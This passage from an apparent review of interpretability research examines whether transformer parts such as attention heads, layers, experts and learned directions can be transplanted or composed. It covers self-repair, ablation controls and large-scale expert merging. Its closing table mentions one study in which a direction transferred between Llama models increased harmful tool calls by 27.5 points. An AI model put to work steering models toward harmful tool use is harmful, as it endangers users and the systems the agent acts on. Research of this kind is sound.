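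The main difference was in how the model finds the right word to copy. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a fourth head lowers that name's score directly. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted all four heads to work as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

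This experiment moved no activation from one prompt to another, and its figure should be read with care. Steering the model away from the wrong colours presumably requires knowing which colours are wrong, so the intervention may supply part of the answer. The later heads provide better evidence, because they responded as expected from the circuit for names. This suggests that the two groups of heads form a unit that works in both tasks. The random-head control was for a different group, which gathers information about the question. Blocking that group's attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, about what random choice among three colours would give, while doing the same to random heads left it at 49.9%.

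A head used in two tasks may not do the same job in both. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identified heads in Pythia-410M that work against the correct answer when the model infers certain rules from examples. Removing one group of these heads during an antonym task lowered the correct answer's score by 1.56 nats, so they supported the correct answer in that task.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied reuse in a setting designed to encourage it. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights on ten ways of editing strings, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for a small set of neurons (a circuit) that could perform it with all other neurons fixed at their average values. They then ran each circuit on the other operations and measured faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit's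 predictions match the full model's.

Most circuits scored well on some tasks they weren't selected for, but many of these tasks have partly identical answers. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, but only 0.01 on the positions where the two tasks' answers differ, so it was still copying. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the largest overlaps in neurons, yet they did comparatively badly on one another's tasks.

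To test composition, they merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one. The table shows the percentage of strings each circuit edited correctly.

| Task | First circuit | Second circuit | Both merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo: write the string, then its last symbol again | Repeat: fails | Reverse: fails | 78 |
| Copy | Repeat: 90 | Reverse: 0 | 80 |
| Reverse | Swap: 27 | Reverse: 96 | 45 |

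The result for echo looks like real composition. Repeating starts by writing the whole string, and reversing starts with its last symbol, so the two circuits together contain what echo needs. But the full model can also perform echo, and merging two circuits restores more of its neurons, which could also explain the result. A fair control would add the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit. The merged circuit also did much worse at reversing than the reverse circuit alone, even though it contained all of that circuit's neurons. Combining two working parts can therefore disrupt one of them, and this can't be predicted from their separate scores.

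## What partial preservation of function shows

If a transplant preserves 60% of a function, as in the earlier invented example, at least seven explanations fit the result. They imply different degrees of modularity in the network, and each predicts a different result in some further test.

| Explanation | Further test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A portable module with a poor interface | Fit a small adapter around the part on unrelated data, and do the same for a random part | The part's recovery rises towards 100%, while the random part gains little |
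| Several functions, only some of which move | Score each function separately | Some recoveries are near 100% and others near zero |
| Dependence on the upstream path | Feed the part the input it received in the donor on the same examples | Recovery rises towards 100%, although an adapter did not help |
| Compensation by other parts | Remove the suspected backups in every condition | Recovery moves far from 60% |
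| A generic effect | Insert equally large trained parts from elsewhere | They also recover about 60% |
| Retraining that relearned the function | Score the transplant before any training, then train a freshly initialized part in the same place | Recovery starts near zero, and the fresh part catches up |
| Shared ancestry | Use a recipient trained from another random start, with a map that passes its own checks | The part does no better than a random one |

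A poor interface is easy to confuse with upstream dependence. An adapter can help if the recipient's stream contains the information the part needs, but in the wrong form. It can't help if no earlier layer has computed that information. Druzhinin's image heads seem more likely to have an interface problem, because they worked on another block's stream as long as they kept their own preprocessing.

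Several explanations can be true at once. In the invented example, a random part recovered 40%, so a generic effect would account for two-thirds of the 60%. The random control can also be misleading. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that when the chosen heads make up most of a layer, a random set matched layer by layer must include some of them.

Retraining part of a network can change how the rest works, even if the rest is frozen. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found that retraining some heads changed what untouched heads attended to, because all of them read the same residual stream.

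### How self-repair affects the recovery

Self-repair makes a removed part look less important than it was. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it after removing whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text, in models of up to 7 billion weights. They calculated how much a head adds directly to the right token's score. If it adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

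Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the stream's size before and after the removal, $z$ the right token's original score and $d$ the direct contribution of a head in the last layer. If no other part responds, the score changes by

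$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\, d .$$

With $z = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% difference in size offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide.

They traced another share to neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less once that output is removed. Attention heads can do the same. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair in one setting to heads that lower the score of a word the model is already predicting.

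Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the group moved them in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later part $r$ followed a straight line:

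$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later neurons and directions tested. It was negative for 52 of these, so those parts counteract the core neurons even in the undamaged model. Deleting the core neurons just removes this opposition.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, perhaps because changing a neuron's value, unlike removing a head, doesn't necessarily shrink the stream. The group also tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name task, in which the model predicts who receives a gift. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all of them as counterweights. But both tasks are narrow, and for the main one the group picked later parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The study therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of self-repair elsewhere.

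The kind of self-repair matters for interpreting a transplant. Suppose that the full signal is worth $p$ points, counterweights cancel $c$ of them, and the transplant supplies a fraction $s$ of the signal. If the counterweights respond in proportion, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(p-c)\,s}{p-c} = s .$$

A component that always cancels the same share of a signal hides some of the damage from removing the signal but leaves the recovery fraction correct. A backup that switches on only when the signal is missing distorts that fraction. Suppose the signal is worth 10 points and the backup 5, so the intact network scores 10 and the damaged one 5. If a transplant supplies 60% of the signal and the backup switches off, the network scores 6, which recovers 1 of the 5 lost points, or 20%. If the backup stays on, the network scores 11 and the recovery is 120%. Removing the backup from the intact,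 damaged and transplanted networks gives the correct 60%.

Self-repair may also depend on how deep the lost layer is. *Is One Layer Enough?* found that, in models that make predictions from tables, later layers restored performance after the loss of a middle or late layer, but mostly not after the loss of an early one.

### Several functions in one head

A recovery of 60% could mean that the transplanted part does its one job imperfectly, or that it has several jobs and keeps only some. If an experimenter scores three functions separately, recoveries of 95%, 80% and 5% have the same average as three recoveries of 60%, but the uneven scores suggest that two functions moved almost intact.

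Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found signs of such shared heads in GPT-2 Small. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each piece connects one direction to another with strength $\sigma_k$. A mask was then trained to keep as few pieces as possible without changing the model's predictions. In the name task, about 9% of the pieces reproduced 77% of the model's predictions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

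Ahmad, Joshi and Modi looked closely at head 6 in layer 9, which helps to copy the right name. One of its directions separates names from actions, another responds to names (often more strongly at their first mention), and a third responds to the first token of the text. The response to the first token might persist wherever the head is moved, or nearly so, while tracking names probably depends more on earlier layers. However, these labels come mostly from what activates each direction, and the researchers say the directions' causal roles remain unclear.

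Other heads seem to have one main job. *Copy Suppression* reports that, on ordinary web text, a single function explains 76.9% of the behaviour of head 7 in layer 10 of the same model. An experimenter therefore has to check each head separately.

### Transplants that switch on a dormant pathway

An experimenter who wants to move just one function of a shared head can transplant a single direction of its output. Experimenters often find this direction by training it to produce the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a transplant can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

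Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero and the third carries the input. Suppose the experimenter moves the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The transplant seems to have moved the input, although the third unit is still 1. The output changed because the difference in the first unit, which is normally irrelevant, activated the second, which is normally dormant.

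Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small's name task. They trained a direction in one feed-forward block to carry the order of the two names from one prompt to another. Transplanting the activation along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but transplanting the activations of the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the component of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, which supports their view that the model uses this second direction.

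In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that real representations often vary along directions with no effect, so a test that penalizes such variation can reject good explanations. They calculate that the third unit's own direction in the three-unit network keeps only 20% of its effect after the test, but this is because they don't rescale the shortened direction to length one. With rescaling, the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the direction keeps its full effect. The example doesn't settle the dispute, because every direction that affects the output in this network passes the rescaled test.

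They also note that the GPT-2 transplant changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts share the task, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

A more recent result suggests a simpler check. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of transplanting each part approximately add up to the effect of transplanting the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. For the feed-forward block in GPT-2, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7 points and the whole block had an effect of −8, so if the approximation holds there, the rest of the block contributed about −55.

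Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess comes mostly from how researchers train the direction. A standard objective rewards larger effects without limit, and in one film-review task it produced a direction that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Stitching layers trained only on the task have a similar problem. A learned transplant that has a larger effect than moving the whole state is therefore not stronger evidence of a separate function.

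### Testing whether two transplants combine

To test composability, an experimenter needs to measure the recipient without a transplant, with transplant A, with transplant B and with both. If $\Delta$ is the change from the untouched recipient, the interaction is

$$I = \Delta(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

The following accuracies are invented.

| Condition | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 |
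|---|---|---|---|
| No transplant | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A alone | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| B alone | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Both | 67% | 58% | 80% |
| Interaction | 0 | −9 | +13 |

In all three recipients, A adds 12 points and B adds 15. In the first, both together add 27, the sum of the separate gains. In the second, they add only 18, perhaps because the two parts contain much of the same knowledge. In the third, they add 40, and B may be using information that A supplies. Single transplants can't distinguish between these cases because they give only the first three rows, which are the same for all three recipients.

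A positive interaction can be consistent with composability. If B is supposed to use A's output, a modular account predicts that B will have little effect alone and a much larger one with A. Experimenters should therefore write down the interaction they expect before running the combined transplant. An interaction of zero is weak evidence of composability when both effects are small, because small changes to almost any smooth network approximately add up.

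The measured interaction between two transplants also depends on the scale. Suppose that each transplant alone raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. Adding the gains would give 110% for both together, which is impossible. If the actual accuracy is 94%, the interaction is −16 percentage points in accuracy but almost zero in log-odds, because each transplant alone adds 1.39 and both together add 2.75.

Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a single effect, because it combines the errors of four scores. If each of the four conditions in the table were tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the interaction would be a little over 4 points, and the −9 would be only modest evidence of overlap.

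The layer swaps between language and mathematics experts came close to this test, and their gains were not additive. Most other evidence comes from removing parts, as in the earlier experiments on deleting layers. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Skipping three adjacent repetitions together did only 15–33% of the damage expected from adding their separate effects, compared with 96–103% for three repetitions spaced apart.

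The joint effect can also be much larger than the separate ones. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that on a sorting task, removing certain parts one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper describes this as 14 times the loss that the separate results predict, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss for one part, not by the sum of the separate losses. If there were five parts, for example, the joint loss would be about three times the sum.

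Even testing every pair of heads may not be enough. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), a method for choosing which heads to switch off improved slightly when its training included larger groups as well as pairs.

### Specialization without reuse

In a 2020 study, Csordás and colleagues drew a distinction that helps to explain partial recovery. They looked for both specialization, using different weights for different functions, and reuse, using the same weights whenever a function recurs. They treated both as matters of degree and often found specialization without reuse.

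The clearest example is the network that learned to do two additions. After losing every weight it needed for the first sum, a recurrent version still got the second sum right almost every time, and a simpler feed-forward version got it right 94% of the time. In another test, one network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The network could have reused its later layers, but it mostly used new weights until few free ones remained.

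Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, using every kind of command, including combinations with "jump". They then kept only the weights needed for a set of commands in which "jump" never appeared in a combination. In a recurrent network, this removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the network did much worse on combinations with "jump". It had apparently learned separate weights for them instead of applying one general rule.

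They suggest that this happens because routing is difficult. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different places. Ordinary weights transform information as they pass it on, so learning a second adder may be easier. If so, a part that performs a clear and separate function may still fail when transplanted because its new location supplies the input in a different format. Attention might make routing easier in transformers, but the small transformer in the command experiment showed the same weakness.

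The study also shows that "60% modular" would be a misleading summary, because a recovery fraction doesn't directly measure how specialized a part is or how easily it can be reused. A part can be highly specialized and still be hard to reuse.

### Graded modularity or a tolerant architecture

One view is that partial survival shows that modularity is a matter of degree. There is no reason to expect a trained network to develop perfectly separate parts, so a part that works fairly well after a move may be as modular as one can expect. The best evidence for this view is that the effect depends on which part is moved. For example, certain transplanted attention queries made a model pick the fruit from a new list, and queries from random heads never did this.

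*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) supports this view with a stricter control. It compares removing a block from an image model with applying disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. How the other blocks compensated depended on what the missing block computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

The opposing view is that function partly survives a transplant mostly because residual networks tolerate damage. Each layer adds to a running sum, so information can bypass a damaged layer, and the network behaves somewhat like a collection of shallower ones. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that language models' loss falls in inverse proportion to their depth. They think this is probably because many layers do similar work and average out one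 another's errors.

If 32 layers each made an independent estimate of the answer and the network averaged them, removing one would raise the squared error by a factor of 32/31, or about 3%. Any layer with a similarly good estimate could repair the loss, so a successful transplant would provide little evidence about what the original layer did.

The two views differ most clearly on whether it matters which part the experimenter moves. If tolerance explains the result, many parts of the same size should do about as well, and the losses should be spread fairly evenly across tasks. Graded modularity predicts that the right part will do better, mainly on its own function. In the invented example, only the 33% recovery measured relative to the random part supports graded modularity.

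Tolerance depends on the training data as well as the architecture. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) found that heads compensated for one another only when the training data had a hierarchical structure. The evidence for compensation between whole layers was weaker.

The training objective may matter too. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two networks with the same unusual six-layer architecture, which keeps information about tokens separate from information about their context. In one network, every layer also had to predict the next token. Kerce reports that removing pairs of heads had effects 5 to 23 times larger in this network than in the control.

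| Task | Test cases | Change with per-layer supervision (points) | Change in the control (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Pronouns that require world knowledge | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The ratio of 23 is the least reliable of these. The confidence intervals for both changes include zero, and a ratio of two such numbers can take almost any value. Removing the heads slightly improved the average result on this task, so the ratio is not evidence that the task depended on them.

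A more basic problem with the comparison is that Kerce removed heads with the same numbers from both networks, but heads with different numbers may do the same job in separately trained networks. The control did have a pair of heads that mattered for gender. Removing this pair lowered the score by 3.3 points, more than the 2.0 points lost in the supervised network. A fairer test would find the most important heads in each network separately and compare those.

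Kerce did not transplant any heads, so the result concerns localization. If per-layer supervision does separate functions, moving one of these heads should transfer its function more cleanly than in the control. But a successful move would not necessarily mean that the heads are more specialized. Every layer in the supervised network makes its prediction with the same output matrix, which may push the layers towards shared coordinates, and this alone could make heads easier to move.

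## Whether findings from small transformers hold at frontier scale

Kerce's networks have only six layers, and some of the clearest evidence for modules comes from even smaller networks. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and parts could become easier or harder to move as models grow.

### Arithmetic modules in tiny networks

Small networks sometimes memorize their training examples and learn the general rule only much later, a pattern called grokking. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether parts of such networks help with related tasks. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. Once a network had grokked one operation, they froze part of it and trained the rest on another.

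Frozen embeddings from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but neither worked well with multiplication. Freezing everything between the embeddings and the output matrix instead let addition and multiplication help each other when training examples were scarce, but transfer to and from subtraction was poor.

Surprisingly, a frozen middle from a subtraction network made subtraction harder to learn. The original embeddings had worked with that middle, so a solution existed, but training didn't easily find it again. Slow learning around a frozen part is therefore poor evidence that the part isn't portable. Fast learning is better evidence that it is, but the trained embeddings may have adapted to the part.

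Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a cleaner division of labour. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19 = ?", with sums taken modulo 59. The first attention layer attaches each variable's name to its number. The second finds the numbers that the sum needs and passes them to a feed-forward block, which adds them. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of the two numbers, the answer's scores are approximately

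$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(W_O W_V\,a + W_O W_V\,b\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the final output matrix and the other matrices belong to the second layer. This formula leaves out the routing entirely, yet it gave the right answer for 99.94% of number pairs. The network uses the same adder whether a problem gives the numbers directly or through variables. It also answered 99.4% of problems correctly when their sums had never appeared in training in any form.

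Csordás and colleagues' network, by contrast, learned two adders. Attention probably helped Exoo and colleagues' network use a single adder, because it can bring numbers from different places to the same block. Exoo and colleagues had also removed the first layer's feed-forward block after finding it unnecessary, so the remaining block was the natural place for an adder.

Tasks like these also favour clean modules because one exact rule covers every example and no other task competes for the same weights. Holding out some sums rewards learning the rule over memorizing answers. A language model has to handle thousands of overlapping tasks, often with approximate rules and many exceptions, so a clean addition module in a two-layer network shows that transformers can learn such modules, but not that large ones usually do.

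### Whether the same heads recur

If training produces the same parts every time, an experimenter can hope to find a matching place for a transplant in another model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small language model, most of them 50 times from different random starts. For each head in one copy, they looked for the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. They scored each head on these matches, with 1 meaning that every other copy has a head with an identical pattern.

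Middle-layer heads were the least stable, and this drop in stability was larger in deeper models. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours, so the heads most worth moving may be the hardest to match. The residual stream was much more consistent between copies, which might help explain why joining whole halves of networks can work even when individual heads have no counterpart.

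It is uncertain whether this trend continues in large models. The largest model in the study had 124 million weights, and the study included only five copies of it. Training with decoupled weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, made heads considerably more stable. Stability fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and large models often process far longer texts. The score does not measure what a head outputs, so heads with similar patterns may still have different effects.

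The same function can appear in different models even if the individual heads that perform it don't match. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) removed small groups of heads from models by different developers to find the ones responsible for induction. The test used 2,000 sequences of mostly random tokens, in which the model had to complete a pair it had seen before. In the three larger models, Xu removed heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. In the smallest, Xu removed the six heads that ranked highest on a general measure of specialization, only three of which were induction heads.

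| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million weights | 6 of 144 (3 induction heads) | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion, of which 1 billion active | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

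In the smallest model, removing any one of the three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, while removing any one of the other three lowered it by at most 1 point. The induction heads mattered in the larger models too, but those models could barely do the test to begin with. OLMo's accuracy fell from 1.00% to 0.05%, or from 20 correct answers to one. The controls were also noisy. In another test on Pythia, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while removing each of eight other sets gave an average of 8%. The OLMoE result is more convincing on natural text, where removing its four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

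Six copies of a 51-million-weight model also learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. A similar measure of specialization identified heads in the first layer of one copy and in the last three layers of the others. Yongzhong Xu reports that removing the heads identified in one copy had no effect on another, but the detailed figures for one pair contradict this. Removing the heads in the same four positions from the second copy did as much damage as removing the second copy's own set. The random heads used for comparison came from later layers, so the test can't rule out that removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage.

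*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests portability more directly. It studies a point in training at which language models do worse than chance on a task. It copies one head's query, key, value and output matrices from a later checkpoint into the same position in the checkpoint at that low point, with no further training.

| Model size | Accuracy after the transplant | Share of the gap to the later model closed |
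|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 68.7% | 35.3% |
| 410 million | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| 1 billion | 81.0% | 40.5% |

One head accounted for a good part of the later skill at all three model sizes, but how much of the logit-difference gap it recovered did not rise or fall steadily with size. The donor and recipient came from the same training run, so the test provides little evidence about moving heads between separately trained models.

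### Interventions in models with 20 to 70 billion weights

Several activation transplants have worked in models with 70 billion weights, including those of function vectors and of the attention queries that moved a request to a new list. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed case in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a list of 24 descriptions, each followed by the matching word, such as "dried grape" followed by "raisin", and asked for the word that fitted a new description.

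Researchers found that 1,180 of the residual stream's 8,192 directions represented concepts in similar ways across the second half of the model. They then corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the activations along those directions, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when the example descriptions were wrong, 88% when the example words were wrong and 98% when the question was wrong. Restoring the same number of random directions recovered much less.

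Restoring single heads showed that most of the effect of the examples entered through heads in layers 17 to 40, and that information about the question entered through somewhat later heads. Removing all 1,180 directions at one layer did only moderate damage, so the model probably has other ways to reach the answer.

Xu and colleagues then moved part of a state between two prompts with different examples. They took the difference between the states for two concepts in the first prompt, adjusted it with a fitted rotation and added it to the state in the second. This made the first concept's word far more likely, with almost the same effect as a difference taken from the second prompt. Both prompts asked for the same kind of answer, so the transplant moved the operation's input, or perhaps the finished answer, but not the operation.

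The group tested six models, including Qwen2.5-32B, and reported stronger effects in the larger ones. Part of that trend may come from the control, which is a random set of directions. The chosen directions make up 14% of the state in the 70-billion-weight model but 75% in the smallest model, which has 3 billion weights. A random set that covers 75% of the state already restores most of it, which makes it harder for the chosen directions to do better than the control.

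McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, took another approach with GPT-OSS-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. They approximated the model's states with a formula that combines a vector $f_i$ for each word with a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, replacing the states of the input with the formula's output lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The group could also subtract one word–role pair and add another, for example to move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. The model usually answered as if the sentence had changed, with an average success rate of 90.3% over 31 kinds of edit.

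McCoy and colleagues calculated these edits from a formula rather than transplanting parts, but the results bear on composability because the effect of each edit was predictable in advance. Editing a word's own states was usually enough to change the word, but changing the structure worked much less well unless later tokens were edited too. A transplant that moves the state at a single token may therefore miss information about structure, even if the model represents it neatly.

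### Transplants above 100 billion weights

The largest weight transplant among these studies is in a model with 671 billion weights. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) combined two DeepSeek models that share an ancestor. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more briefly. The hybrid took its routed experts (the ones the router chooses between) from R1, and its attention, router and shared experts (the ones that process every token) from V3-0324. Without further training, it reached about R1's level on tests of mathematics, conversation and code, and wrote about 40% fewer tokens.

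The group suggests that the routed experts play a central role in R1's reasoning. That is plausible, but their own description of the model shows how large this "part" is. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer and 37 billion weights in total. If $r$ is the number of routed weights and $o$ the number of all others, in billions, then

$$r + o = 671, \qquad \tfrac{8}{256}\,r + o = 37, \qquad\text{so } r \approx 654 .$$

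About 97.5% of the hybrid's weights therefore came from R1. One could equally describe the experiment as a transplant of V3-0324's attention and router into R1, which made R1 less wordy. Combining R1's attention with V3-0324's experts would show how much of the reasoning the other 2.5% of the weights can reproduce, but Klagges and colleagues did not test that combination.

They also averaged the two models in many proportions, and none of the resulting hybrids was broken, as one would expect if fine-tuning had changed the weights only slightly. But one behavior changed abruptly, as the hybrids began to use R1's marker for the end of its reasoning only when R1's share passed about 50%.

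Engineers at NVIDIA have rearranged layers in a model almost as large. In *FFN Fusion*, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) cut Llama-3.1-405B to 253 billion weights, which left 50 consecutive layers without attention. They divided 49 of these into four groups and ran the layers in each group in parallel. Before any further training, accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.2% to 82.8%, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates written answers, fell from 8.83 to 8.35 out of 10.

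In a related model with 49 billion weights, reversing the order of such layers did about as little harm as running them in parallel, while removing them did more. This fits the earlier finding that layers can nearly commute without doing the same thing. Order matters more when the layers include attention. The same model scored 80.7% on MMLU unmodified, 80.0% with two groups of four complete layers running in parallel, and 56.1% with four such groups.

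Bercovich and colleagues say that the method works better at larger scale, but their figures support this only weakly. On the average of the two tests, with MT-Bench converted to a 100-point scale, the 253-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points, while the smaller one, with 26 layers merged into three, lost 3.0. The larger model had more layers running in parallel, but two models can't establish a trend.

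The smaller versions of these Llama models came from a method that builds a library of substitute layers. *Puzzle* (2024) trains each substitute separately to imitate one original layer, using the original model's states as input. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) uses this method to assemble a new model from Llama-3.1-405B, choosing one block per layer. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies a version of it to GPT-OSS-120b.

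The substitutes show that a large model can work with new parts if they are trained to fit its interface. They are weak evidence of portability, because each is trained for one place in the model. *Puzzle* also warns that separately trained blocks may not be compatible and that their errors can accumulate through the model. Further training of the assembled model can hide these problems.

### Whether experts are natural modules

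Experts look like ready-made modules, because a router can use or skip each one separately. At least some can be moved between distant layers with only moderate damage. *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers* (2026) describes a pilot study that replaced experts in layers 24 to 32 of a 36-layer model with 4 billion weights, using their most similar counterparts from layers 1 to 8. Prediction became moderately worse, while random replacements caused a sharp breakdown. The choice of expert clearly mattered, but the matched experts may have been near-duplicates, which would produce this result even if most experts worked only in their own layer.

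Other figures overstate how interchangeable experts are. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced one of a layer's chosen experts with one that the router had ranked just too low to use. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's combined output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. This figure is high partly because the other chosen experts stayed in place. If a layer adds up eight unrelated outputs of equal size, replacing one with another unrelated output of the same size still leaves a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. Lower-ranked experts normally contribute less than an equal share, which brings the expected similarity closer to 0.949.

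The importance of the top-ranked expert also depends on the model. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the damage from replacing that expert and from replacing all the other chosen experts together. Replacing the top expert did more damage in every tested layer of a DeepSeek model and of Mixtral, but less in two of the three layers tested in OLMoE. A transplant of a single expert could therefore succeed in one model and fail in another just because the models divide work among their experts differently.

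Routing between experts may make other parts of a network specialize more clearly. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports that attention heads in small arithmetic networks were more clearly specialized when the feed-forward block consisted of experts. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from comparing attention patterns in very small models.

### The largest model for each kind of transplant

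The table gives the largest relevant model among the studies discussed so far.

| What moves | Study | Largest model | Result | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, to an earlier checkpoint | *Copying Before Suppression* | 1 billion weights | 40.5% of the gap closed | No |
| Query, key and value weights, to other layers | Cao and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | MMLU from 46.7% to 43.4% with 10% of attention weights shared | No |
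| Groups of heads, to the next layer | *Pangu Light* | 11 billion | Average score 33.1, against 30.2 for ordinary pruning | Yes |
| Layers, to run again | Chen, Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | Gains of 0.2 to 1.1 points | No |
| Feed-forward layers, to run in parallel | Bercovich and colleagues | 253 billion | MMLU from 84.2% to 82.8% | Not before this score |
| Substitute layers | *Llama-Nemotron* | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | A working, more efficient model | Yes |
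| Experts, between related models | Klagges and colleagues | DeepSeek, 671 billion | About the donor's level | No |
| Half a network, between separately trained models | Chen, Merullo and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Perplexity of 15 or 27, against 11 and 12 for the originals | Only the map |
| A direction, between models of different sizes | Bonás and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Harmful tool calls up by 27.5 points | Only the map |
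| Attention queries, between prompts | Sharma and colleagues | Llama, 70 billion | The request moved in 86.3% of cases | No |

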